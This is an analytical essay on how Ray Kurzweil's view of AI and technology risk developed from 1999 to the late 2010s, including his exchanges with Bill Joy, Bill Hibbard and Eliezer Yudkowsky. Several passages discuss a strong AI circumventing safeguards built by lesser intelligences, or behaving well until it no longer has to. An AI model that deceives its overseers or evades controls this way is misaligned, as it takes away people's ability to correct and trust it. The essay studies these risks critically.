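# Ray Kurzweil on the dangers of AI, 1999 to 2024

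## How much danger did Kurzweil see in 1999, and how did he answer Bill Joy?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and writer. He built an early machine that reads print aloud to blind people, then music synthesizers and speech-recognition software. Since around 1990 he has published books predicting that machines will match and then surpass human intelligence. He expects this to go well for people. Since 1999 he has also written that the technologies he looks forward to could destroy humanity, and much of what he says about AI risk comes from trying to hold both beliefs.

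Kurzweil bases his forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each generation of technology helps people build the next, so progress compounds, and it compounds fastest in computing. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that computers doubled in speed every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the 1950s and 1960s, and every twelve months by the late 1990s. On that trend, they would match the memory and speed of a human brain around 2020. He knew that capacity alone would not produce intelligence. He expected the software to come from brain scans, which would let engineers copy the brain's circuits, and from neural networks that learn by reading. He expected machines to pass the human level without a pause, because electronic circuits run at least a million times faster than neurons and machines can share knowledge far more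 easily than people can. In later books he calls AI at or above the human level "strong AI".

Kurzweil also expects people to merge with AI by connecting their brains to nonbiological intelligence, at first through implants, and moving more and more of their thinking into it, until humans and AI are no longer separate. This merger changes what it would mean for AI to overtake humanity. In the prologue he predicts that by the end of the twenty-first century something else on Earth will be more intelligent and capable than people, but he adds that whether this is true depends on how we define "human". If a mind that runs on silicon and descends from a human one counts as human, then nothing has overtaken humanity.

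### The dangers in the 1999 book

Kurzweil focuses mostly on things that copy themselves. Chapter seven covers nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom. Nanobots (robots too small to see) would be useful only in the trillions, and the only affordable way to make that many is to have them build each other. Each one therefore needs a mechanism to stop it copying itself. If a software fault disabled that mechanism, the nanobots would keep turning carbon, including living things, into more nanobots. Kurzweil reassures readers that engineers already write very reliable software for autopilots and hospital life support, and that no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by mistake. He admits that this is "not entirely convincing", and that he worries more about somebody causing runaway copying on purpose.

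He also worries about engineered disease, which he expects to become a danger sooner. Between chapters he talks with Molly, an imaginary reader who ages along with the forecasts, and in the 2019 chapter she tells him about an attack in Oklahoma in 2013. A former student releases a flu virus with a greatly increased mutation rate. Contaminated batches of the antidote delay the authorities by forty-eight hours, and sixteen thousand people die. Molly says another day's delay would have been far worse. Elsewhere she asks how people will protect themselves from such weapons, and he answers that they will use more bioengineering against bioengineered weapons and more nanotechnology against nanoweapons. He later develops this idea into a case for defensive technology, meaning technology that detects, blocks or repairs the harm another technology does.

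Kurzweil writes less about AI itself. In the epilogue, under the heading "Failure Modes", he lists what could stop a technological species before it merges with its machines: nuclear war, runaway nanobots, software viruses, engineered pathogens, and self-replicating robots that fail to follow Isaac Asimov's three laws (rules from science fiction that forbid robots to harm people). He gives the robots a few lines and treats them as a larger sort of nanobot, dangerous mostly because they multiply. He does not list the danger of one very capable machine with aims of its own.

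Kurzweil did see a danger in AI, though. In chapter eight he remarks that people take comfort in having a hand on the computers' plug, but that the computers really have their hands on ours. He predicts that machines will not stay as docile as they were in 1999. At the end of chapter six, his imaginary reader asks how humans will fare against machines vastly more powerful than all human brains combined. He replies that the more advanced side always wins, as when *Homo sapiens* met the Neanderthals and Europeans met the peoples of the Americas. She suggests that we stop building the machines. He says the law of accelerating returns makes this impossible, because we would have to repeal economic competition and human curiosity, and that people will never turn down the benefits anyway. She concludes that if we can't beat them we will have to join them, and he agrees that we will. Merging with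 the machines is more or less the only answer to the danger from AI in the book.

It serves some people better than others. In the 2099 chapter, people without implants cannot meaningfully take part in conversations with those who have them. They still live alongside the enhanced, whom "grandfather legislation" requires to respect them. Kurzweil does not call this a danger, but a reader who thinks the unenhanced are the people whose future is at stake probably would.

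### Kaczynski's passage, and Kurzweil's reply to it

In chapter eight, the section "The New Luddite Challenge" opens with a long quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people over seventeen years. Kaczynski imagines a world in which machines do everything better than people. He argues that people could lose control to machines without handing over power or having it seized. As society grows more complex, decisions made by machines bring better results, so people let machines make more of them. Eventually people can no longer run the system themselves, and turning the machines off would amount to suicide. If humans do keep control, he argues, a tiny elite will hold it and have no use for everyone else.

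In the main text, Kurzweil grants that Kaczynski makes a compelling case about the damage that came with industrialization, but he rejects the proposed return to nature because there is too little nature left and there are too many people. He concludes that we are stuck with technology. He replies more fully in the dialogue with Molly, where he says he was surprised how much of the manifesto he agreed with. He accepts Kaczynski's claim that technology is one system, so nobody can throw out the bad parts and keep the good. He disagrees only with the judgment that the bad outweighs the good. He thinks the potential gains are worth the risk, "but this is a belief", which he says he can't easily demonstrate. When Molly asks whether we are to risk the survival of the human race for what he has called a spiritual quest, he answers, "Yeah, basically."

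Kurzweil never answers Kaczynski's argument that people will drift into dependence on machines. When Molly asks whether we aren't already as dependent as Kaczynski describes, he agrees that we are, but says the machines are not yet as intelligent. His later chapters show the drift happening. In his 2019, the law still requires a responsible human behind each decision, but people make few decisions without consulting machines. In his 2029, virtual magistrates decide most court matters, officially as agents of a human judge, and Molly explains that there is no choice because the issues are too complicated. People realize that civilization can no longer disengage from machine intelligence. This is Kaczynski's scenario almost step for step, without the despair. Presumably Kurzweil finds it tolerable because the people are turning into machines as well. But he gives no reason to think that people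 will merge with machines before they come to depend on them, and in his 2029 the implants that enhance memory and reasoning are only just becoming available.

### Joy reads the preprint

Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, met Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference in the autumn of 1998 and got a partial preprint of the book. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in the April issue of *Wired*, Joy recalled feeling sure that Kurzweil was understating the probability of a bad outcome. Kaczynski's passage about drift troubled him most. He saw some merit in its reasoning even though one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of his. He raised the problem with Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, but Joy was still worried.

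Joy contrasted the new technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons needed rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons tended to need large-scale activity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he shortened to GNR, would need none of these. Companies were developing them for profit, and knowledge alone would be enough to misuse them, so a small group or one person could do what only states had been able to do. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Self-replication added to the danger because a single bot could make many copies of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

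Joy thought there would be enough computing power for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and that it would then be a small step to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. He also rejected merging with machines, the one answer Kurzweil had given, because he thought a person who downloaded into a machine would not stay human in any sense we understand.

Joy doubted that defences could hold. He considered a proposal by Eric Drexler, the pioneer of nanotechnology, for a kind of immune system that would protect the biosphere from dangerous replicators. He objected that such a shield might develop an autoimmune disorder and attack the biosphere itself. He said only that genetics and robotics were too powerful to shield against in the time available, and that the side effects of developing shields would be at least as dangerous as the threat. Joy's conclusion depends on this step, but it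 has the least support of any in the essay, because he worked through one example and merely asserted the rest.

Joy argued that if shields won't work, the remaining option is relinquishment, which meant not developing technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His models were the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the treaties of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that GNR would be harder to police, because the research has commercial as well as military uses. Enforcement would require inspection on an unprecedented scale, a code of conduct for engineers, and whistleblowers. The precedent is also weaker than he suggested, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention but kept running a large secret weapons programme.

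Joy argued against Kurzweil by quoting his estimate that we had "a better than even chance of making it through", along with his caveat that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Joy compared this with the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30 percent risk of human extinction. He found neither encouraging, and pointed out that both leave out horrible outcomes short of extinction. Kurzweil's original sentence, in the epilogue, is about any planet entering its decisive century of computing, with Earth as his example. He doesn't explain how he reached the estimate. Taken literally, it allows for a nearly 50 percent chance of ruin. "Making it through" also means reaching the merger, so a world in which machines run everything and unenhanced people can't follow the conversation would count as a success.

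### The rebuttal of October 2000

Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy in *Promise and Peril*, published in the magazine *Interactive Week* on 23 October 2000. He began by agreeing that the dangers were real, and said he often ended up defending Joy in public debates against people who thought the technologies impossible. These sceptics assumed that the pace of change would stay the same, whereas he held that the rate of major technical shifts doubles about every ten years, so that the twenty-first century will bring something like 20,000 years of progress at the old rate. (The figure works if one counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. A smooth curve gives nearer 15,000.) Kurzweil acknowledged that faster progress brings pathogens closer along with cures, and said that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon have the means to make something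 more destructive than an atomic bomb.

Kurzweil then argued that the benefits and the dangers come from the same tools. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and he asked whether we should tell cancer patients that we are cancelling the research because somebody might misuse it. He added that people of two centuries ago would have thought it mad to live beside today's nuclear arsenals, yet hardly anyone now would go back to their short and disease-ridden lives. The argument has some merit, but only people who have survived the risk so far can make that comparison.

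So the question became how much technology to give up. Kaczynski wanted to renounce all of it, while Joy, as Kurzweil read him, wanted "broad relinquishment" of whole fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil thought this unworkable because nanotechnology is the end result of miniaturization, which a great many groups are pursuing for different reasons, so no one could cancel it like a single project. He argued that any company or nation that dropped out would be committing economic suicide. He also argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave the dangerous expertise to the least responsible people, including terrorists. This last argument is his best, because defenders need that expertise too.

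In its place he proposed fine-grained relinquishment, which meant giving up particular designs or practices while letting the field go on. One example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, that nanotechnologists should not build anything that can replicate in a natural environment. Another was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, in which a replicator has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so whoever runs the server can refuse to send them. Living cells can't work this way because they carry their own DNA, so Kurzweil thought nanotechnology could be made safer than biotechnology in this respect. He also wanted regulators, "immune" responses for each technology, and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, which he acknowledged would reduce privacy.

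The broadcast architecture looks like a sensible guard against accidents. It does much less to stop deliberate misuse, which Kurzweil himself had called the bigger danger a year earlier, because someone who wants a weapon will build the instructions in. His objection to Joy's broad bans, that bad actors will ignore them, therefore also applies to his own narrow ones. But his plan lets the legitimate field survive and work on defences, so its success depends on how good those defences are.

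Kurzweil again quotes, with approval, Kaczynski's claim that we can't remove technology's bad parts and keep its good ones. Taken literally, that rules out fine-grained relinquishment too. Kurzweil's argument works only if the good and the bad are inseparable across a whole field but separable in a particular design. This may well be true, but he doesn't argue for it.

### Does the computer-virus case hold up?

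Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defence works. Defences had largely kept up with these self-replicating programs, despite early fears that they would destroy the networks they lived in. He put the damage at much less than a tenth of 1 percent of the benefit we get from computers and communication links. He answered the objection that computer viruses don't kill people by arguing that this strengthens his case. Because viruses are rarely lethal, more people write them and defenders stay fairly relaxed. He said the response to a lethal self-replicating threat would be vastly more intense.

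He gives no calculation for the figure. Even if it is right, it averages many small losses from which people recovered. An existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, can't be averaged this way, because a single failure is enough. If a defence has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, the chance that it holds for a century is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or about 37 percent. For even odds of holding that long, the yearly chance of failure would have to stay below 0.7 percent.

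The point about a more intense response is fair, but a more intense response doesn't provide more time, and time ran out in the Oklahoma story. Joy had also pointed out six months earlier that runaway replication on a network at worst takes down a machine or a service, while GNR replicators would do their damage in the physical world. Kurzweil's own fiction depicts a more serious problem than his statistic suggests. In the 2099 chapter, Molly reports that scanning for software pathogens uses more than half of the computation on the Web.

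Near the start of the rebuttal, Kurzweil lists Joy's fears in order: designer pathogens, then nanotechnological replicators, then, if we survive those, robots more intelligent than we are. He asks who's to say that these robots will stay reliably friendly to humans, but he doesn't come back to the question. Each remedy he proposes is aimed at replication or at human misuse. A server that withholds building instructions, for example, is little help against a machine that can outwit the people who run the server, and in 2005 he conceded that barriers of this kind fail against strong AI. He also doesn't offer the merger of humans and machines as an answer, or respond to Joy's doubt that anything human would survive it. Perhaps he let the matter go because he expected the robots to arrive last.

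### How the dispute narrowed

Even in October 2000, the two men's views were closer than their reputations suggested. Kurzweil wrote that they agreed technology should keep advancing and that its dark side needed active concern. If they disagreed, it was about the "granularity" of relinquishment. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he reported that Joy had later said he never meant broad relinquishment. The *Wired* essay partly supports this. Joy wrote of limiting "certain kinds of knowledge", and he thought golden rice, a crop with engineered vitamin A, was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. But he never said which research he would stop, so readers could reasonably think he meant whole fields.

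On 17 October 2005 Kurzweil and Joy published an article in *The New York Times* about the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. The United States government had put the virus's full genome into a public database. They argued that the genome was a recipe for a weapon and that nobody should have published it, and they called for a crash programme of defences against new viruses. They wanted a limit on knowledge, as Joy had before, but a narrow one that left the rest of virology alone. Kurzweil had already held back information himself. In the 1999 book he tells Molly that he deliberately left the dangers of bioengineering out of his previous book on intelligent machines because he didn't want to give the wrong person any ideas.

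## Why did he say in 2005 that no technical defence would hold against strong AI?

Kurzweil had asked in his reply to Joy whether intelligent robots would stay friendly, but he dropped the question until *The Singularity Is Near*. The Singularity is his name for the period around 2045 when he expects machine intelligence to have transformed human life and merged with it. Chapter 8, which starts on page 391, covers the dangers on the way there. Much of it repeats the reply to Joy, in places word for word, but he writes far more openly about AI and is less reassuring.

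He expected each of the GNR technologies to protect people from the one before it. Engineered viruses would be a threat until the 2020s, when nanobots in the bloodstream would be able to destroy any virus. Nanobots would then be the greater danger, until strong AI arrived and kept the defences ahead of the weapons. Hostile AI would be a greater danger still, and he had no fourth technology to defend against it. *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (2006), a lecture he gave in July 2005, shortly before the book came out, explains that a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat. He said that nanobots are more intelligent than viruses and strong AI is more intelligent than nanobots, but people have nothing more intelligent than strong AI to defend them.

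Kurzweil expects strong AI to guard against nanobots, but his dates leave a gap here too. In chapter 5 he dates full nanotechnology to around 2025 and strong AI to around 2029, so people would live with nanobots for about four years without that protection.

### Ninety minutes to destroy the biosphere

Kurzweil calculates how fast runaway nanobots could spread. He estimates that all living matter contains about 10^45 carbon atoms and one nanobot about 10^6, so it would take about 10^39 nanobots to use up all that carbon. A single nanobot would reach that number in about 130 doublings, because 2^130 is roughly 1.4 × 10^39. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, had estimated that each copy would take at least 100 seconds, so 130 doublings would take at least 13,000 seconds, or about three and a half hours.

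His carbon figure is much too high because his endnote counts all the organic carbon on Earth, most of which is in rock. The error hardly matters, because even if the true figure were ten thousand times smaller, the nanobots would need only about 13 fewer doublings and would finish about 22 minutes sooner.

Kurzweil points out that real nanobots would be slower, because anything so small travels slowly. The destruction would move outward as a front and take weeks to circle the globe, so people would see it coming. He therefore imagines an attacker who spreads the nanobots first. For several weeks they take up only one carbon atom in every 10^15, which is too few for anyone to notice. Once they are everywhere, they multiply in place. Growing by a factor of 10^15 takes about fifty doublings, or 83 minutes, which he rounds to ninety, and half of the damage would come in the last hundred seconds.

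Nobody could design a defence in that time. Kurzweil therefore wanted a nanotechnology immune system in place beforehand, made of nanobots spread throughout the environment that would destroy rogue replicators while they were still rare. Freitas thought factories producing defenders that can't copy themselves would be enough. Kurzweil agreed for the early stages, but he expected the defenders would eventually have to replicate too, or the attackers would outnumber them.

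In the dialogue that closes the chapter, Kurzweil has an imaginary Charles Darwin raise a problem with this. Self-copying defenders seeded through the biosphere look exactly like the first stage of the stealth attack, and a hacker who changed their software could start the second stage. Kurzweil's own character replies, "yes, well, we'll have to be careful about that, won't we?" He adds that software security will be critical to survival.

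Kurzweil answers Joy's worry about an autoimmune disorder by saying that human immune systems sometimes attack the body too, yet people would not last more than a few weeks without one. That is a fair reason to want some defence if dangerous nanobots exist. But an autoimmune disease kills one person and the species survives, whereas there is no second biosphere if a nanobot defence attacks this one.

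### Where the AI scenario should be

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, called it puzzling that the section on dangers (pages 397 to 400) has scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI (*Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, 2005). Kurzweil gives the number of carbon atoms in a nanobot but doesn't say what a hostile AI might want, how it might gain power over people, or what anyone would notice beforehand.

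The closest he comes to explaining this is a passage on "runaway AI" in chapter 5. He accepts the argument that a strong AI could study its own design and improve it, that the improved version could do the same, and that each round would take less time than the last. He disagrees only about when this would start. He says a hundred people from a shopping mall wouldn't get far if asked to improve human intelligence, even with the brain's design in front of them. A machine that passes the Turing test, by holding a conversation as well as an ordinary educated person, would be in the same position. A machine equal to a hundred trained scientists and engineers, and later to a million, would be able to do it. He expected a machine to pass the test around 2029 and the great expansion of intelligence to come only in the mid-2040s.

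That theory is about how fast AI will improve and barely covers how AI might do harm. It still improves on the few lines about robots in the 1999 book. By 2005 Kurzweil thought the emphasis on robots was a mistake, because an intelligent enough system would find some way to act on the world and could build itself a body if it needed one. He also wrote that superintelligence "innately cannot be controlled", whereas people could at least try to manage nanotechnology.

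### The defence programme, and what regulation does to it

Kurzweil sets out his programme on pages 422 to 424. He wants the United States to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defensive technology, an amount he puts at less than 1 percent of GDP, and says he had asked Congress to do so. At first, most of the money would go to antiviral medicine, especially methods that could work against many viruses, because nobody will have time to develop a separate drug for each new weapon. Spending on defences for nanotechnology and AI would grow as those technologies came closer. He also wants random, confidential testing of blood samples around the world to catch new pathogens early, and stronger international bodies such as the World Health Organization.

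He allows for well-defined, temporary moratoriums like the one geneticists adopted in 1975, though he doubts that nanotechnology will need them. He also gives the police and intelligence agencies a large role. He expects that by the 2020s people will have software running in their bodies and brains, and that governments will sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it. He calls the potential for abuse obvious and says only that society will have to find a middle road.

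The programme also includes faster approval of new medicines. Scientists working on a vaccine against a bioterrorist's weapon need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, which the bioterrorist ignores, so regulation slows only the defenders. Kurzweil contrasts medicine with software, where there is almost no regulation and defences against viruses appear quickly. He puts the delay for new health technologies at five to ten years, and says that each year's delay in treatments for heart disease causes a million American deaths. That number is too high, since heart disease killed about 650,000 Americans a year at the time. But he is right that regulators get blamed much more for a patient who dies in a trial than for patients who die waiting for a treatment.

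He says safety rules are still appropriate, and calls them a form of fine-grained relinquishment. In chapter 9 he claims that regulation has had no measurable effect on the technological trends he describes (page 470). This seems to conflict with his complaint that regulation holds back vital defences. Both could be true, since a trend across many fields may continue while one vaccine waits for approval. But stopping a particular pathogen in time depends on that vaccine.

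The argument about attackers and defenders applies much less well to AI. A terrorist would ignore a regulator, but an unfriendly AI might come from a law-abiding company that has misjudged its own system and would apply for any permit the regulator required. Kurzweil doesn't discuss this case. Hibbard observed that when Kurzweil discusses government regulation in chapter 9, he asks whether it will stop progress but never whether AI needs it.

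### Why the programme stops at strong AI

Kurzweil says that his programme won't be enough for AI. On page 424 he writes that no purely technical strategy can work, because "greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" that a lesser intelligence designed. The broadcast architecture, for example, works only while the nanobots are too stupid to get round it.

He supports the word "always" mostly with history. In the lecture he says that the civilization with the more sophisticated technology has generally prevailed, "for good or bad". That shows intelligence is an advantage, but not that it overcomes every barrier. Prisons hold many people who are cleverer than their guards. A big enough gap in intelligence might change this, and nobody would want to rely on guards who must never make a mistake. But Kurzweil can rule out technical measures altogether only if greater intelligence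 overcomes every barrier, and he doesn't argue for that.

His principle also concerns only measures that a lesser intelligence produces, so it doesn't rule out using one strong AI to restrain an equally capable one. He comes close to this in the closing dialogue, where he says strong AI will protect people from malevolent nanotechnology. Ned Ludd, another imaginary guest, adds that this assumes the AI is on our side, and Kurzweil agrees.

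Eliezer Yudkowsky had already founded the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit, to work on what he called "friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described the design features and mental architecture that he thought would make an AI benevolent. Today this would count as work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users, or humanity, actually want. Kurzweil cites the paper with respect and repeats Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its designers have to "get it right the first time". But he concludes that, although such proposals are useful for discussion, nobody can yet devise a strategy that will "absolutely ensure" that AI has human values.

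That was true, but he doesn't hold nanotechnology to the same standard. There he accepts that each layer of protection will work only up to a certain level of sophistication, and still concludes that society should give the research its highest priority. The same reasoning would have supported a large research programme on friendly AI. He promises money in general terms for defences against AI as it gets closer, but names something else as his main strategy.

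### "It will be us"

His main strategy is to make it more likely that AI will share "our values of liberty, tolerance, and respect for knowledge and diversity" by fostering those values in society now. He admits that this is vague. On page 420 he adds a brief argument about markets, which he calls subtle. He expects strong AI to come from many separate projects, in small steps that must each win acceptance in the market. Systems people dislike will fail, so those that survive will embody widely held values. Secret government programmes would lack this market feedback, and banned research would go underground.

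This argument is partly right, because customers do notice faults that designers miss, and many competing projects are safer in some ways than one. But customers are less intelligent than a strong AI, so by Kurzweil's own principle a clever enough system could get past them too, for instance by behaving well until it no longer had to. The market also works by trial and error, and earlier in the same chapter he writes that we can't rely on that for existential risks.

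His other argument depends on the merger of people and machines. AI will be in our bodies and brains, he says, and "it will reflect our values because it will be us". In the lecture he says that AI is emerging from within our civilization, so it is not an alien invasion. "Us" can mean people whose brains are joined to AI, in which case their values might carry over. It can also mean anything our civilization produces, since Kurzweil counts nonbiological intelligence that derives from human civilization as human. In this second sense AI will be "us" whatever it does, so the statement gives no assurance about its values.

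Kurzweil told his audience in Vermont that unfriendly AI was the most daunting challenge of the three, and that there is not much you can do if a more intelligent system is bent on your destruction. He offered openness, democracy and the free exchange of information as the best available answer, but conceded that it was not foolproof. He used nearly the same words in the book.

### Hibbard's objections

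"But which of us?" Hibbard asked. He expected it to be the wealthy and powerful at first, and everyone else later if the wealthy and powerful allowed it. He pointed out that people also build and control nuclear weapons, yet nobody concludes that the weapons reflect our values and so need no regulation. Without regulation, he argued, AI would extend the existing competition between people and between armies. He thought the gaps in intelligence between people could grow larger than the gap between people and their pets, and that this might affect how much people respected one another. He wanted the public to know this and to have a choice.

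Kurzweil partly answers this starting on page 469, where he argues that information technology begins as an expensive product that works poorly and only the rich can buy, and ends up good and nearly free. The price of AIDS drugs, for example, had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars per patient per year to around a hundred in poor countries. In 2005 he put the delay between early and general adoption at about a decade, and he expected it to shrink to two or three years by the mid-2020s. If he is right, the rich won't keep the technology to themselves permanently.

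But he also says that the artificial part of people's intelligence will at least double every year. At that rate, someone three years behind would have at most an eighth as much of it. He remarks that enhanced people will win any debate about whether to enhance people, because they will be far better debaters. This would do little to reassure Hibbard. Cheap implants also don't settle whose values count, since cruel people can buy them too, and Kurzweil concedes at the end of his programme that there is no consensus on what our values should be.

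Hibbard's next objection was that Kurzweil trusted an open market with AI while arguing, in his newspaper article with Joy, that the government should not have published the genome of the 1918 flu. Hibbard described this as a preference for secretive government programmes. Kurzweil has the better argument here, because withholding one genome fits his support for fine-grained relinquishment and is quite different from having the state develop a technology in secret. But the objection does expose a gap in his position, because he names particular things that biologists should not publish and nanotechnologists should not build, but no particular thing that AI researchers should not do.

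Kurzweil has no good answer to Hibbard's objection to the claim on page 424. Hibbard said the claim fails if designers build the greater intelligence so that it doesn't want to get round the safeguards, since a system that is able to break out also needs a reason to. Some people would still build AI that broke the rules, so Hibbard wanted resources to go into compliant AI that could detect and eliminate it. He noted that this was very close to Kurzweil's own plan for genetics and nanotechnology, where Kurzweil admits that the defences are hard to build but says we must build them anyway. Kurzweil's hope that AI will share our values is also a hope about what it will want. He and Hibbard therefore disagree mainly about whether engineers can do anything to give AI those values, and Kurzweil says only that they can't be certain of success.

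Designing a machine to want the right things is harder than Hibbard made it sound. In 2001 he had proposed building machines to recognize expressions of human happiness and value them. In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to Hibbard and several mailing lists, Yudkowsky (2006) treated this as a mistake that many AI researchers had made. A machine that values the expressions might find ways to produce them without the happiness.

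The two critics also disagreed about regulation, on which Yudkowsky was nearer to Kurzweil. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, had complained that Yudkowsky's institute ignored politics, and quoted the institute's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

### Would people merge with AI in time?

Yudkowsky criticised the book's prediction of the merger itself. In *Re: Anti-singularity spam* (2006), a message to a mailing list, he called Kurzweil a serious and honest futurist but said the book contained "far, far too many details to be true". He was applying the rule that A and B together can never be more likely than A alone. By that rule, creating smarter-than-human intelligence by any route must be more probable than creating it by merging people with machines through brain implants and nanotechnology. Experiments by the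 psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had shown that people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely.

In the same message he quoted a chapter he had written on how this error produces false reassurance. If someone says a danger is under control because of five separate things, the failure of any one may be fatal. Kurzweil's case also depends on several things going right, though the passage wasn't about him. Engineers have to develop implants that extend thought, most people have to accept them, the enhanced people have to keep up with AI that isn't attached to anyone, and they have to have good values. If each of these had an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 41 percent.

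Yudkowsky admitted that this was not yet a refutation, since one could say the same about a detailed physics textbook and he had not shown that any particular detail was wrong. He later gave a reason for doubting the merger in an interview quoted in the 2016 blog post *yudkowsky disagreement with kurzweil*. He said that a century after the first cars, people could barely begin to fit a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, and a car would still be faster. Improving an old design can be much harder than building a new one. If that holds for minds, the first superhuman intelligence will be a machine that no one has merged with.

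Kurzweil's best reply is his argument about the shopping mall. If human-level AI needs about fifteen years before it can improve itself quickly, people have those years to merge with it. But he also says that machines can share whatever they learn and combine the peak skills of many experts, which people in a shopping mall can't do. These advantages would shorten that period, and they would help a separate machine at least as much as a person with an implant.

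## What did he say about AI risk during his years at Google?

Kurzweil started work at Google on 17 December 2012 as a director of engineering, working on machine learning and language processing (The Next Web, *Renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google to work on machine learning*, 2012). Google cofounder Larry Page had noticed his new book on machine intelligence, *How to Create a Mind*, according to *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a collection of interviews with AI researchers. After joining Google, Kurzweil was writing about the dangers of AI as an employee of one of its leading developers.

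His main statement from these years is a short essay, *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, which Time published in December 2014. The magazine's author note mentions his books but not his job at Google. Kurzweil was replying to Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Hawking had warned that a full AI would redesign itself and "could spell the end of the human race", as Thought Leader, a South African commentary site, quoted him. Kurzweil had accepted in 2005 that AI would eventually improve itself, but he doesn't discuss this in the essay. He describes films in which a few people fight for control of "the AI", or the AI fights humanity, and says AI isn't entering the world that way.

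A few weeks later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, published *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). It complained that Brooks and Searle, two other sceptics, had answered a stereotype about evil robots instead of the arguments of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014. The same complaint applies equally to the opening of Kurzweil's essay.

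### Two billion hands

Kurzweil writes that AI is already "in 1 billion or 2 billion hands" rather than in one or two. He says a child in Africa with a smartphone has better access to knowledge than the American president had twenty years earlier. He expects people to still come into conflict, but with AI available to every side.

The child can use AI on her phone, but she can't change how a company trains its next system or stop the company from releasing it. Far fewer people make those decisions than use AI, and many of them worked for Google. The company had paid $650 million for the AI laboratory DeepMind, according to Dowd (2017) in the *Vanity Fair* article *Elon Musk's billion dollar crusade to stop the AI apocalypse*. Ford called DeepMind the largest and best-funded project aimed at human-level AI, and noted that seven of his 23 interviewees had worked for Google or its parent company.

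Kurzweil came closer to addressing the question of control in November 2017, in a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations titled *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. He recommended open-source data and algorithms, and said Google had put all its AI algorithms in the public domain with TensorFlow. That was an overstatement, because TensorFlow is a toolkit for building neural networks, and Google did not release much of what it built with it. Still, open source gives outsiders more power over the technology than having a phone does.

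Widespread access to AI also gives more power to the small groups that Joy had worried about. If two billion people have AI, it will be harder for a dictator to monopolize but easier for a terrorist to obtain. Having that many users also won't remove a dangerous flaw in a system.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, addresses the same issue in a 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to spread power over AI across more companies and countries. Kurzweil had described that power as already spread out.

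### Falling violence

Kurzweil's essay next cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) as reassurance. Kurzweil reads it as showing that the rate of death in war is hundreds of times lower than six centuries ago, and the murder rate tens of times lower. He thinks people believe the opposite because they now hear much more about what goes wrong.

Even if the figures are right, they describe averages, and the fear about AI concerns the worst case. Kurzweil himself told the Council on Foreign Relations that 50 million people died in the Second World War, that technology had made the war worse, and that nuclear weapons had since made it possible to destroy humanity several times over. So the largest possible death toll grew even as the rate of killing fell over the centuries. The figures also cover only what people do to one another. They apply to AI only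 if it takes on the values of the people who make it, which Kurzweil's critics doubted.

### The Asilomar conference as a model

Kurzweil's favourite precedent in these years was a 1975 meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Scientists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms. As he tells it, they met to assess the dangers and work out a strategy, and produced guidelines that the industry has revised ever since. He wrote in Time that there had been no significant problems, accidental or intentional, in the 39 years since the meeting. In 2017 he said that the abuse of biotechnology had harmed no one.

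A count of zero is too low if it includes medical accidents. Jesse Gelsinger, an eighteen-year-old volunteer, died in a gene-therapy trial in 1999 after doctors gave him an engineered virus. But the catastrophe people feared had not happened, and the record was better than Kurzweil had expected, since his 1999 book had placed the Oklahoma flu attack in 2013.

It is hard to know how much the guidelines contributed to this record. Terrorists don't follow them, so the absence of attacks may be due more to the difficulty of making a weapon, and making one is getting easier. Thirty-nine years is also a short time in which to judge the risk of rare disasters. Even if the chance of one had been 2 percent every year, there would have been a 45 percent chance of having none in that time. Kurzweil partly agrees. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the good record doesn't mean "we can cross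 it off our list", because the guidelines have to change as the technology improves.

The analogy between biotechnology and AI is weakest on the point he had stressed in 2005. Unlike a bacterium in a sealed laboratory, a strong AI might look for a way out. Kurzweil drew the same distinction in 2017, when he said that technical strategies exist for biotechnology and nanotechnology but that intelligence is "inherently uncontrollable". If he's right, a good record in biotechnology gives little reason to expect one in AI.

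He also leaves out the geneticists' temporary moratorium, which he had cited in 2005 as an acceptable kind of restraint. In the 2017 interview he still recommends Asilomar as a model, but he lists slowing AI among the "extremes", alongside banning it.

### Is there enough time?

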